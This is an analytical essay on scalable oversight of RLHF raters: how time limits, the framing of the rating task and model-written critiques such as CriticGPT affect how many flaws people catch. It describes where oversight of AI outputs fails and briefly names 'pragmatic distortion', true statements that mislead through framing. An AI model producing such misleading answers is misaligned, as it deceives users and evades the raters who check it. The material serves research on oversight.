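Here t is the number of minutes spent searching. The ceiling, c, is the share of flaws the rater could recognise with unlimited time. The search rate, λ, is how quickly the rater finds those flaws. In any short interval, the chance of finding a given recognisable flaw that is still undiscovered is λ times the length of the interval, so the share of recognisable flaws still undiscovered shrinks as e^(−λt).

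If c = 0.6 and λ = 0.2 per minute, a recognisable flaw takes five minutes to find on average. These values are illustrative, as nobody appears to have measured either one for RLHF raters. With them, the rater has found 27% of all flaws after three minutes of searching, 57% after 15 minutes and 60% after 50. The first minute adds 11 percentage points, and the sixteenth adds about half a point.

The time limit also has to cover reading. If reading takes four minutes, a 15-minute limit leaves 11 minutes for searching, and the rater finds 53% of flaws, compared with 60% under a 30-minute limit. On these assumptions, halving the limit lowers the share of flaws found by about six points. But this result depends heavily on the search rate. If each check is slower, so that λ is 0.05, the rater finds 25% of flaws under the shorter limit and 44% under the longer one. Halving the limit therefore does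 much more harm when every check requires visiting a government website than when flaws are easy to find.

More time cannot raise the ceiling in this model, because the ceiling depends on what the rater can recognise. A change in Google's rating work probably affected that ceiling. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report from December 2024, raters working through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could previously skip prompts that needed expertise they didn't have. New instructions told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, which is fair but doesn't help with an error in the specialised part. If a rater without the relevant training could recognise only 20% of such errors, 15 minutes of searching at the faster rate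 would find 19% of them, and another hour would add one percentage point. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the item to someone better qualified, who in this model would have a higher ceiling.

A rater who misses a flaw can also still choose the right answer. Suppose that answer A has one decisive flaw and answer B has none. If raters who miss the flaw choose at random, half of them will be right, so the label is correct 64% of the time after three minutes, 79% after 15 and 80% after 50. Guessing hides much of the benefit of extra time. But if raters who miss the flaw choose A because it sounds more confident, the label is correct only when they find the flaw, which is 27% of the time after three minutes (worse than chance), 57% after 15 and 60% after 50.

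The model also gives a reason to be careful about replacing one slow rater with several fast ones. Suppose five raters each search for three minutes, and the flaws beyond the ceiling are the same for all of them. The chance that at least one rater finds the flaw is 57%, the same as for one rater searching for 15 minutes. The chance that three or more find it is only about 25%, slightly lower than for a single rater searching for three minutes. If everyone who misses the flaw accepts the answer, those who find it will usually be outvoted. The five raters would do better if whoever found the expired subsidy could tell the others. Each rater also has to read the answers, which takes 20 minutes in total, compared with four for a single rater.

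Real searching isn't random. A rater who works through the claims in order won't keep returning to the same one, and so will do better than the formula predicts. But recalculating a payback period reveals nothing until the sum is nearly finished, so the first few minutes might produce no gain. Long enough access to the web might raise the ceiling, if the rater uses it to learn how heat pumps work. The formula also ignores correct claims that the rater wrongly rejects, which could become more or less common as the rater gets more time.

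### Experiments that change the time

Time made a large difference in *QuALITY*, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2022) wanted questions that nobody could answer reliably by skimming. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually somewhat shorter than a word) and take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. One group had only 45 seconds with the passage, enough to search for a keyword or read a couple of paragraphs. Others had no time limit.

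Only about half of the questions were answerable within the 45-second limit. Without a limit, people answered 93.5% of all questions correctly. They still scored about 89% on the harder half, which most of the timed readers had got wrong. That score is roughly the ceiling in the search model, and the timed readers were far below it.

The size of the gap is partly due to how Pang and colleagues built the dataset, since they rewarded writers for questions that hurried readers would fail. The answer to every question was also somewhere in the passage. A rater checking whether a subsidy has expired has no guarantee that the answer is in front of her, so extra time would probably help her less reliably. Comparing 45 seconds with no limit is also so extreme that a developer can't use the result to choose between allowing 15 minutes and 30.

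*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) found, by contrast, that cutting the time for shorter judgements did not have to lower quality, and that some limits improved it. Online workers judged whether documents were relevant to a search query, under several time limits or none. The study measured quality by how well their labels matched those of expert assessors. The best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document.

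Part of the explanation is surely that relevance is quick to judge. A reader can often tell from the title and a paragraph whether a document is about the right subject, so the search curve flattens within seconds. But the formula can't explain why a limit would improve the labels, because under it extra time never makes them worse. A plausible explanation is that a deadline changes how people work. Someone with no limit may drift off or leave the task open while doing something else, and a short timer keeps their attention on the document. Allowing raters more time therefore doesn't ensure that they spend more time working.

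No published study appears to have randomly assigned raters to different time limits on RLHF-style comparisons and then checked their labels against a reliable gold label. This is surprising, given how much developers spend on these labels and how simple the experiment would be. Testing raters on a few hundred pairs of answers with known flaws, with limits of 3, 15 and 50 minutes, would give a first estimate of both the ceiling and the search rate.

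Existing logs are poor evidence of whether extra time makes raters more accurate, because raters slow down on difficult items, where they are also more likely to be wrong. Slow judgements could therefore be less accurate than fast ones even if every extra minute helped. Comparing projects has the same problem. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators spent seven times as long per item as He and colleagues' did, but on much harder material, so the difference in their results can't be put down to time.

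### Fatigue

Less time per item also means more items. In eight hours without a break, a rater could judge 32 pairs at 15 minutes each, 160 at three minutes or 480 at one minute. One would expect label quality to fall as the day goes on.

The largest study of the question found no such decline over long periods. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) examined nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where some people had repeated the same job for weeks or months. The quality of each person's work remained very stable and could be predicted from their first five tasks. This is good evidence that repetition doesn't inevitably make people careless, but weaker evidence about a rater at the end of a shift. The tasks were mostly short descriptions and questions about images, and workers could stop whenever they liked.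 Tired workers may therefore have left, which a contractor with a quota and a timer is less free to do.

Preference raters have been studied less. In a study by He and colleagues, annotators could rest between batches because explaining each judgement took considerable mental effort. Judging a batch of ten took under ten minutes, but judging and explaining it took about an hour. The researchers did not measure fatigue, which they list as a limitation.

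*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the worry that the same working conditions change many raters' judgement in the same direction. Most research on annotator bias looks instead at differences between people, such as their background or views. If everyone on a project becomes more willing to accept a confident answer in the last hour, they will all make the same kind of error.

Whether tiredness produces shared errors depends partly on the order of the items. If all raters see the items in the same order, they will all be tired when they reach the heat-pump question. If each rater gets a different order, one will see that question fresh and another at the end of the day, and their errors will fall on different items. For this kind of reason, He and colleagues shuffled the conversations within each batch. Shuffling takes almost no effort, but it only spreads the errors across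 items, and raters who are too tired to look up a subsidy will still miss it.

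## How the question put to the rater changes what is found

Extra time helps only if the rater uses it to check something, and some questions are easy to answer without checking anything. To see how much the question matters, suppose that answer A, which recommends the heat pump, has three flaws:

- It counts a subsidy that expired last year, so the nine-year payback period is wrong too.
- It doesn't mention that the homeowner's old house would need larger radiators. Answer B leaves this out as well.
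- It describes three households that saved money with a heat pump. All three accounts are true, but those households live in new, well-insulated homes, and hers is draughty.

A developer could ask about this answer in six ways, running roughly from the broadest question to the narrowest.

| Task framing | Question to the rater | Flaws in A that the label can record |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | How good is this answer, from 1 to 7? | None separately; they can only lower the number |
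| Comparing | Which answer is better? | None separately, and the radiators not at all, because B shares that flaw |
| Marking passages | Which passages do you like or dislike? | The subsidy and the three households; the radiators have no passage to mark |
| Listing flaws | What is wrong with this answer? | All three |
| Checking one claim | Does a subsidy cover part of the price? | The subsidy |
| Confirming a flaw | A reviewer says the subsidy has expired. Is that right? | The subsidy |

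The last column shows only what each label has room for. The rater still has to find the flaw, or at least recognise it.

### Scoring and comparing

A rater can give a plausible score without reading the answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score a small language model's answers from 1 to 7. About 80% of the scores were above 4, so someone who gave every answer a 6 would have been within one point of the recorded score about 80% of the time. Answer A is clear and specific, so it could easily get a 6 despite its three flaws. If it got a 4 instead, the developer wouldn't know whether the rater had objected to the subsidy or the tone.

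A rater comparing two answers can guess and be right half the time, and judging by style does better when the sounder answer is also better written. Annotators interviewed for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) said that when answers were especially long, they sometimes skimmed and relied on heuristics to choose. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, warns that comparisons can amplify unimportant differences in tone or style. Comparisons can also point raters to a real difference, such as the subsidy, but not to a flaw that both answers share, such as the missing radiators.

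Bansal and colleagues also had people compare the same answers directly, with the option of calling them equal. On 500 pairs, the direct comparison matched the preference implied by the scores only 41% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

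Raters using the same format also disagree. When Bansal and colleagues checked one rater's comparisons against the majority of three others, with half credit if only one side had chosen "equal", agreement was 63%. Scoring agreement between the two formats the same way also gives 63%. Ordinary disagreement between raters could therefore explain most of the inconsistency between formats, though this check is rough because the labels may not have been combined identically.

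The evaluation format affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively. The difference between those two gains may be noise, but a developer who ran only one of these evaluations could have misjudged how much the training format matters.

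### Marking and correcting passages

A rater can correctly mark a rambling paragraph or an unexplained term on sight. She is more likely to leave a fluent false statement unmarked, and may even like it for being specific.

Marking passages added only 36 seconds, or 9%, to the seven minutes that CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators spent on a plain comparison. On average, they marked about ten passages per pair of answers and ticked around 40 boxes to give their reasons. That leaves three or four extra seconds per passage, so they must have formed most of these opinions while reading, and they can't have used the extra time to look anything up. Marking passages therefore records more of what raters already think without making them check more.

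The marks were still useful for training. A model rewrote each disliked passage, and the versions before and after the change became a new preference pair. Answers averaged 4.7 disliked passages each, so two answers produced 9.4 new pairs plus the original comparison, or 10.4 pairs instead of one. CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs, since some kinds may be more useful than others.

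They also compared models trained on equal numbers of pairs. In human evaluations, a model trained on the rewrites had an Elo score of 1620, and a model trained on ordinary preferences had a score of 1465. With that gap, the first model would be expected to win about 71% of comparisons. The evaluation covered only 40 prompts and the margins of error were wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. It also used an 8-billion-parameter model, and the method may do less for a frontier model.

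Annotators rarely marked exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues see this as useful variety, because the instructions didn't ask annotators to mark every good or bad passage. For a developer looking for errors, however, an unmarked sentence may be one that nobody examined.

A rater who finds a bad passage could also repair it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, compared three annotation methods. With onPanda, a tool from their company, StepFun, the annotator finds the first wrong token and picks or types a replacement, and the model then rewrites everything after it. In post-editing, the annotator corrects the model's text by hand. In ranking, the annotator orders four answers and records whether the best one is good enough to train on.

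Three annotators worked on 21 image-description prompts, split into three groups of seven. Yang and colleagues rotated the methods in a Latin square, so that each group of prompts was annotated once with each method and no annotator saw the same prompt under two methods. This kept a slow annotator or a hard group of prompts from counting against only one method.

| Method | Median time | Mean time | Comparisons won | Prompts with an acceptable answer |
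|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting with onPanda | 330 seconds | 516 seconds | 66.7% | 21 of 21 |
| Post-editing | 681 seconds | 711 seconds | 54.8% | 21 of 21 |
| Ranking four answers | 336 seconds | 684 seconds | 28.6% | 11 of 21 |

The saving in time over post-editing looks substantial, though it is smaller in the means than in the medians. The evidence on quality is weaker. GPT-5.5 judged the comparisons in the table, and when people compared onPanda's results with the post-edited ones, they preferred onPanda's in only 54.8% of pairs. Each method also ran on different software, so the study can't separate the effect of the task from that of the interface, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The scores for acceptable answers are perfect by design, because annotators kept editing until the answer was good enough.

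The ranking result shows a general weakness of comparisons. On 10 of the 21 prompts, the annotator ranked four answers and found none acceptable. If Yang and colleagues had not asked the additional question, their data would have shown a winner for each of those prompts and no sign that it was unfit for use. Correction has a different weakness because it depends on the annotator noticing the error. If she fixes an awkward word in answer A but accepts the subsidy, the model will then write a payback calculation that includes it.

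### Listing flaws

A rater asked to list flaws can correctly submit an empty list without checking anything if the answer is sound, or fill the list with complaints about length and tone if it isn't. She can also report that the answer leaves out radiators, but only if she knows that old houses may need larger ones.

Even professionals leave many errors unmarked. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations of news articles and recorded the type and severity of each. When two translations of a text contained the same error, the translators marked it consistently in only 27% of cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When they saw the two translations side by side, consistency rose to 67.5% and 79%.

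Experience may explain some of this gain, because the translators marked single translations in 2023 and pairs in 2024. But it can't explain all of it, because within the 2024 data, consistency was 15 to 21 points higher for translations that had appeared side by side than for those that hadn't. The translators also seem to have found more errors in the side-by-side task, at least from Chinese to English. When Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages from one translation system, they found that many of the accuracy errors marked in that task had gone unmarked in the earlier one.

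AI graders show a different pattern. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), they ranked translations better when they saw them side by side, but they found fewer of the errors. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of errors found fell from 39% to 33%. A second output seems to help a grader see differences but may also draw its attention away from everything else.

Song and colleagues also had the translators make plain comparisons without listing errors, at an estimated saving of about a third compared with marking one translation at a time. This ranked the translation systems in much the same order, but the translators declared more ties, 19% and 16% for the two language pairs, compared with about 7% when the winner came from separate error lists. Plain comparison is therefore a reasonable way to choose between systems, but it leaves no record of what was wrong with either.

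### Checking a claim or a reported flaw

Fifteen minutes is plenty of time to look up a single claim, such as the one about the subsidy. But a rater who answers "true" without checking will be right as often as such claims are true.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared judgements of single sentences with judgements of whole answers. Six physicians evaluated 300 answers to patients' questions, a third written by doctors and the rest by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians judged each answer, and each of the six used both formats. Their agreement on whether the content was correct, corrected for chance, was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.9 for sentences. *LongEval* (2023) had found a similar improvement for long summaries. However, the physicians in *CQA-Eval* judged nearly every sentence correct, and people who accept almost everything will almost always agree, so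 the higher agreement is weak evidence that they found more errors.

The scores for the doctors' own answers are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, these answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when physicians judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged them sentence by sentence. The higher score is probably closer to the truth, since a medical team had curated the answers. Asking about the whole answer therefore seems to have led physicians to underrate correct answers. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters mistook brevity for lower quality, because the doctors wrote less than the models did.

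Judging six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for judging the whole answer. Judging only three sentences took about as long as judging the whole answer and gave ratings close to those from six. Checking three sentences works for estimating a model's overall accuracy, but not for catching a particular mistake. If answer A has 25 sentences and the rater checks three at random, she will miss the sentence about the subsidy 88% of the time.

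Confirming a flaw that someone else has pointed out is an even narrower task. The rater doesn't have to suspect the subsidy herself, and checking it might take three minutes. She can also agree without checking, and she will be right whenever the reviewer is. The errors that remain are the reviewer's, either mistaken objections that the rater accepts or flaws that the reviewer never raised. If the reviewer doesn't mention radiators, the rater has no reason to think of them.

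### When the rater cannot judge

All six questions assume that the rater knows enough to answer them, but she may not. Google's raters at GlobalLogic could once skip prompts outside their expertise, but TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that they had mostly lost this option. The new wording, as quoted by Engadget, was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters could now skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and needed a special consent form.

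Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reports the reply that a Google spokesperson, Shira McNamara, gave TechCrunch. She repeated the company's position that ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, but said that in aggregate they help Google measure how well its systems work. Google also told Engadget that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood. But ratings can do damage even when a developer uses them only for measurement, because a model will look more reliable on specialised subjects than it is if raters accept errors they can't recognise.

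The harm to training data depends on how people guess. Suppose 100 raters compare the heat-pump answers, B is better, and only 40 of them know enough to judge. Of those 40, 36 choose B. The reward model's scores then depend on what the other 60 do:

| What the other 60 raters do | Votes for B | Votes for A | Reward model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record "cannot assess" | 36 | 4 | B ahead by 2.2 points |
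| Guess at random | 66 | 34 | B ahead by 0.7 points |
| Choose A because it sounds confident | 36 | 64 | A ahead by 0.6 points |

Recording "cannot assess" keeps these guesses out of the data and gives the developer a reason to send the item to someone who knows about subsidies. Google's new rule kept some of this information by requiring raters to add a note when they lacked the knowledge. The harm may be small if Google sets those ratings aside or gives them less weight, but neither outlet reports whether it does.

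A tie is a poor substitute for "cannot assess", because it can mean either that the two answers are equally good or that the rater can't tell which is better. Reward model training may also leave ties out. In Bansal and colleagues' study, raters called 31% of the pairs equal, and the training method discards ties because it needs a winner in each pair.

Letting raters decline items creates other problems. If they decline whatever looks slow to judge, the remaining labels will mostly cover easy items. If they earn nothing for a declined item, they may guess anyway. Google's point about style suggests a partial solution, which is to ask about clarity and accuracy separately and allow "cannot assess" for each. A rater who knows nothing about subsidies could then record that answer A is easier to read without also endorsing its figures.

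### Flaws that belong to no single sentence

Narrower questions may only move the difficulty elsewhere. A rater who checks the accounts of the three households sentence by sentence will find nothing false, yet together the accounts mislead a homeowner with a draughty house. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls this pragmatic distortion, meaning technically true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems, points out that counting only plainly false statements would also miss omissions.

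Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test using misleading texts of this kind. They took summaries of books and television episodes, split them into events, and had a model retell the same events in a different order. In their example, a man is violent, his partner leaves him, and she then goes out with someone else. In the reordered version, her evening out seems to have provoked the violence.

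They then tested whether automatic evaluators could tell the misleading versions from the accurate ones, on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o mini scored 50 when it checked one fact at a time and 64 when it read the whole text. People might do better than this fairly old model at reading the whole text, but they would have the same problem when checking single facts, because a misleading text made of true statements passes every check.

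In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians agreed more on whether an answer was relevant to the patient's question when they rated whole answers (agreement of 0.71) than when they rated single sentences (about 0.3). Their agreement on whether the answer warned of risks was poor in both formats, perhaps because they had to think of what it should have said. Bologna and colleagues also note that checking sentences separately can miss errors that appear only when the sentences are read together, for example in dosages.

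The objection is therefore partly right, but moving the difficulty can still be worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues improved on the existing fact-by-fact methods by over 8% when they added a check on the order of events. Similarly, a heating engineer could write two more questions for the rater: "Does the answer say whether she needs larger radiators?" and "Do the households in the examples live in homes like hers?" The rater can answer both quickly without knowing much about heating, because the engineer has already done the difficult part, and the same questions can be used for every answer about heat pumps.

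Such a checklist covers only the flaws its author foresaw. To catch the rest, someone has to read the whole answer and judge whether it would mislead the homeowner. A developer who breaks answers into claims still needs to pay someone to read the whole answer and take enough time to think about it.

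## Model-written critiques as help in finding errors

A rater can confirm a reported flaw without searching for it, but someone else has to find it first. A developer can have a model read the answer before the rater does and write critiques for the rater to check. In the heat-pump example, one critique might be "The subsidy in answer A ended last year."

Confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it, but some critiques are as hard to judge as the answer itself. To confirm that an answer underestimates future gas prices, a rater would need a forecast of gas prices. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a question about solving climate change, which may turn into difficult questions about economics that may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

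Even if each critique is easy to check, eight checks of three minutes each take 24 minutes, more than twice the time the rater has left after reading. A wrong critique can take as long to check as a right one, and if she accepts it without checking, she will mark down a sound answer.

OpenAI tested critique assistance on its own contractors in two studies, published in 2022 and 2024. Both used models that are far out of date. Current models should write better critiques, but they also make mistakes that are harder to spot, so the percentages below are a historical baseline and not an estimate for 2026.

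### Summaries with eight critiques

In the 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues worked with summaries that cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story. In one example, a summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the story is actually set in a video game. They trained a model on critiques that their raters had written, then had it write eight critiques of each summary.

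The raters' job was to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone. Others saw the model's critiques, ranked by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was, and could adopt one with a click and edit it. Each question had three summaries: one written by the model, one written honestly by a person, and one in which the same person had hidden a flaw. Each kind of summary was tested with and without critiques, and a different rater worked in each of the six conditions. Raters had no time limit, and their instructions were to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time.

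A rater who submits more critiques may have found more flaws, or may only have accepted more bad advice from the model. The planted flaws help distinguish the two, because the person who planted each flaw wrote it down and later checked whether the other raters had found it and whether the rest of their critiques were valid.

| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without help | With eight critiques |
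|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% of the time | 45% of the time |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The rise from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 18 points. The steady share of valid critiques suggests that raters with help were not just accepting every suggestion. They still submitted more invalid critiques because they submitted more critiques overall. The figures imply about 0.23 invalid critiques per summary without help and 0.39 with it. Even with no deadline and a list of suggestions, raters missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

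Model-written critiques also changed how raters judged the model's own summaries. Without the critiques, raters found something to criticise in 54% of these summaries and gave them an average score of 5.6 out of 7. With them, the figures were 78% and 4.9. These summaries had no planted flaws, so it is unclear how much of the drop in score was justified. Most of the additional flaws raters reported were minor, and most involved missing material, but they also reported more major and critical flaws.

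In an earlier trial, the researchers varied the number of critiques and timed the raters:

| Critiques on screen | Minutes per summary | Critiques the rater submitted | Minutes per critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

Raters spent about six minutes in every condition. Critique assistance appears to save time in the last column because raters who had it submitted more critiques in those six minutes. The second four critiques added slightly less than the first four (0.25 against 0.32). This trial counted critiques without checking whether they were valid.

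The main experiment gives an early sign that help can replace the rater's own search. Raters with help submitted about 50% more critiques than raters without it. But they adopted about as many critiques from the model as unaided raters found themselves, so they must have written only about half as many of their own. Some of the adopted critiques presumably described flaws they would have found anyway.

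A list of critiques also leaves out some of what the model can detect. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had a flaw. They then chose the better of two summaries using either these yes-or-no answers or a person's view of how serious the model's written critiques were. Using the yes-or-no answers led to better choices, and this advantage didn't shrink in larger models. The model could apparently recognise some poor summaries without being able to write down what was wrong with them, and a rater who sees only critiques doesn't benefit from that ability.

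### Planted bugs and CriticGPT

Summaries are fairly easy to check, and the researchers thought this left little room to show the value of help. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied a harder task, checking the code that ChatGPT writes for its users. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model that commented on particular lines of code. They trained it by RLHF, with contractors ranking critiques instead of answers.

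Most of the training data came from planted flaws. The procedure had four steps:

1. A contractor edited code from ChatGPT so that it contained a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. The contractor ran an existing critic on the code, and was supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule.
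4. The contractor compared several critiques of the code, recording whether each one included the bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, meaning trivial complaints.

With a written description of each planted bug, everyone knows what to look for. Contractors agreed with each other much more about whether a critique had included that bug than about whether it was comprehensive. The weakness is that people plant different bugs from the ones models produce. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than those in a second set, which contained ChatGPT's own errors that a rater had already caught. The second set is more natural but is biased towards errors that people can see. Neither set covers the natural errors that every rater missed, which are the ones a developer would most like to know about.

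Contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT reviewed the same code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per item. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline an item. Even so, they caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did.

CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on planted bugs of the same kind. But ordinary ChatGPT also caught substantially more bugs than the contractors without such training. The third step should also have put the models at a disadvantage, because contractors were selecting bugs that a critic sometimes missed. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely beat both models, and limit their claim to the experienced contractors who do this work in practice.

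They give three reasons for the contractors' poor results, in order of importance. Contractors made fewer comments when they worked alone, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for instance), and some of the bugs were simply hard to spot. Only the second and third reasons concern limits on what a rater can recognise. A reviewer who spends 50 minutes on an item and makes few comments has probably stopped looking, or stopped writing things down, after finding one or two problems. Longer deadlines wouldn't obviously fix that, but a list of suggestions might.

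Critiques with more comments were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. On answer A, a critic limited to two comments might mention the subsidy and the radiators, while one asked for ten might also claim, falsely, that heat pumps stop working below freezing. To control this balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each item and chose the one with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage of code the critique commented on. A larger bonus produced longer critiques. The researchers didn't know which bonus size would yield the best training data, since finding out would require a separate RLHF run for each.

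Finally, contractors and CriticGPT worked as a team. The contractor's form already contained the critic's comments, which the contractor could keep, edit or delete. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own.

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
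| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The contractor on the team removed bad comments but did not help it find more bugs. Removing bad comments is useful because a rater who believes in an invented bug will mark down good code. Other contractors, who didn't know the source of each critique, did not clearly prefer the team's critiques to those CriticGPT wrote alone. On ChatGPT's natural errors, they chose the team's critiques over an unaided contractor's in 60% of comparisons, and CriticGPT's over an unaided contractor's in 63%, a difference well within the margin of error.

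### Rechecking the "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. Most of these did not involve code, so they were unlike the critic's training data. When the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that a first contractor had called flawless.

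The 6% and the 24% have different denominators, so they don't show that critiques help raters find four times as many bad answers. The 6% is a share of all the "flawless" answers, while the 24% is a share of only those that the critic flagged, and the researchers don't report how many it flagged. If the critic flagged one answer in four, the bad answers found with its help come to 6% of all the "flawless" answers, the same share as a second rater found. If it flagged half, they come to 12%.

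The comparison is fairer as a way to decide how to spend reviewing time. A developer with time to recheck 100 answers would get about 24 downgrades by choosing flagged ones and about six by choosing at random. But the contractors who rechecked flagged answers had also just read an argument for lowering the score, and there are no gold labels to check whether they were right to accept it. Having a second group recheck the flagged answers without seeing the critiques would separate the critic's ability to pick out bad answers from its influence on the rater.

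*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes annotators who recorded facts about research papers, such as whether people or models had labeled a dataset. The researchers used output from GPT-4.1 mini to recheck 100 records that had already passed human quality control, and judged 26% of them wrong. This is good evidence that quality control can miss many errors, but weaker evidence that the model helped find them, because nobody rechecked the same records without it. Automatic evaluation also made some of the same mistakes as the annotators, so a model-aided recheck probably misses errors too.

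### Choosing between two answers

RLHF usually needs raters to compare outputs, and the evidence that critiques help with comparisons is much weaker. Saunders and colleagues began with comparisons and found that raters chose faster when they had critiques. To measure accuracy, the researchers used the combined verdict of five unaided raters as the gold label. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate by this standard, but model-written critiques produced only a small gain that was within the noise. The researchers dropped the task because detecting any effect took so much labelling.

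The gold label may have hidden part of the benefit, since a rater who acted on a real flaw that all five had missed would count as wrong.

McAleese and colleagues used contest-style programming problems, for which a test suite gave them a better gold label. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the setup was uneven, because ChatGPT had made many attempts at each problem while the critic had only one attempt at finding the resulting bug. The critic was also an early version, so a stronger one might have helped.

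Guessing may partly explain such weak results, because it hides some of the benefit of critiques when raters compare two answers, as it does with extra time. If critiques raise the share of raters who find answer A's one decisive flaw from 27% to 45%, as in the summary experiment, and the rest choose at random, the share who choose B rises only from 63.5% to 72.5%. A standard calculation suggests that reliably detecting the 18-point rise would take about 110 judgements in each group, and the nine-point rise about 420. The critic will also criticise answer B, and any rater who believes an invented flaw there may choose the wrong answer. A study can therefore find no significant effect on comparisons even if the critiques are helping. This doesn't explain the contest result, though, because the critic there mostly failed to find the bugs.

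In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging critiques is easier than writing them. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full time as annotators, and allowed them 20 minutes per question. The multiple-choice questions came from Chinese exams, so each had a known answer. Here, a "critique" is an assessment of two proposed answers that ends with the critic's own choice.

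Wen and colleagues began with a version that used only people. On mathematics questions, raters who answered unaided were right 66% of the time. Raters who saw two of those answers and assessed them were right 83% of the time, and a third group, who also saw two such assessments, were right 91% of the time. Because later raters drew on more people's work, they also calculated how accurate a majority vote of unaided raters would be for the same total effort. In mathematics, the vote would be right 82% of the time, nine points below the third group. On the other four tests, the third group was ahead of the vote by about two to five points. Passing work along a chain therefore had some advantage over voting, but it was much smaller than the rise from 66% to 91%.

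They then replaced the earlier people in the chain with AI models, using questions that were too hard for most of the raters. The table shows the raters' accuracy for three combinations of test and model. The models are two sizes of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024.

| Test and model | No help | Two AI answers | AI answers and critiques | Also critiques of the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
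| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Raters who saw them were five to seven points more accurate than the AI itself, so they weren't just copying. Adding critiques raised accuracy by another three, two and eight points. Each percentage appears to come from 64 questions, so the critiques changed the result by two, one and five questions. Another layer of critiques lowered accuracy slightly in all three rows. Wen and colleagues call the results promising, and the critiques may well have helped, but differences of one or two questions don't establish that.

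### Code reviewers with AI help

Code review, in which one developer checks another's changes before release, resembles critique-assisted rating, and software companies have quickly adopted AI help for it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment in which 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of short programs with planted issues. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, started another third from a GPT-4 review, and started the rest from a review that correctly described every planted issue. The researchers had written these correct reviews themselves but told the developers they were generated automatically.

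| | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
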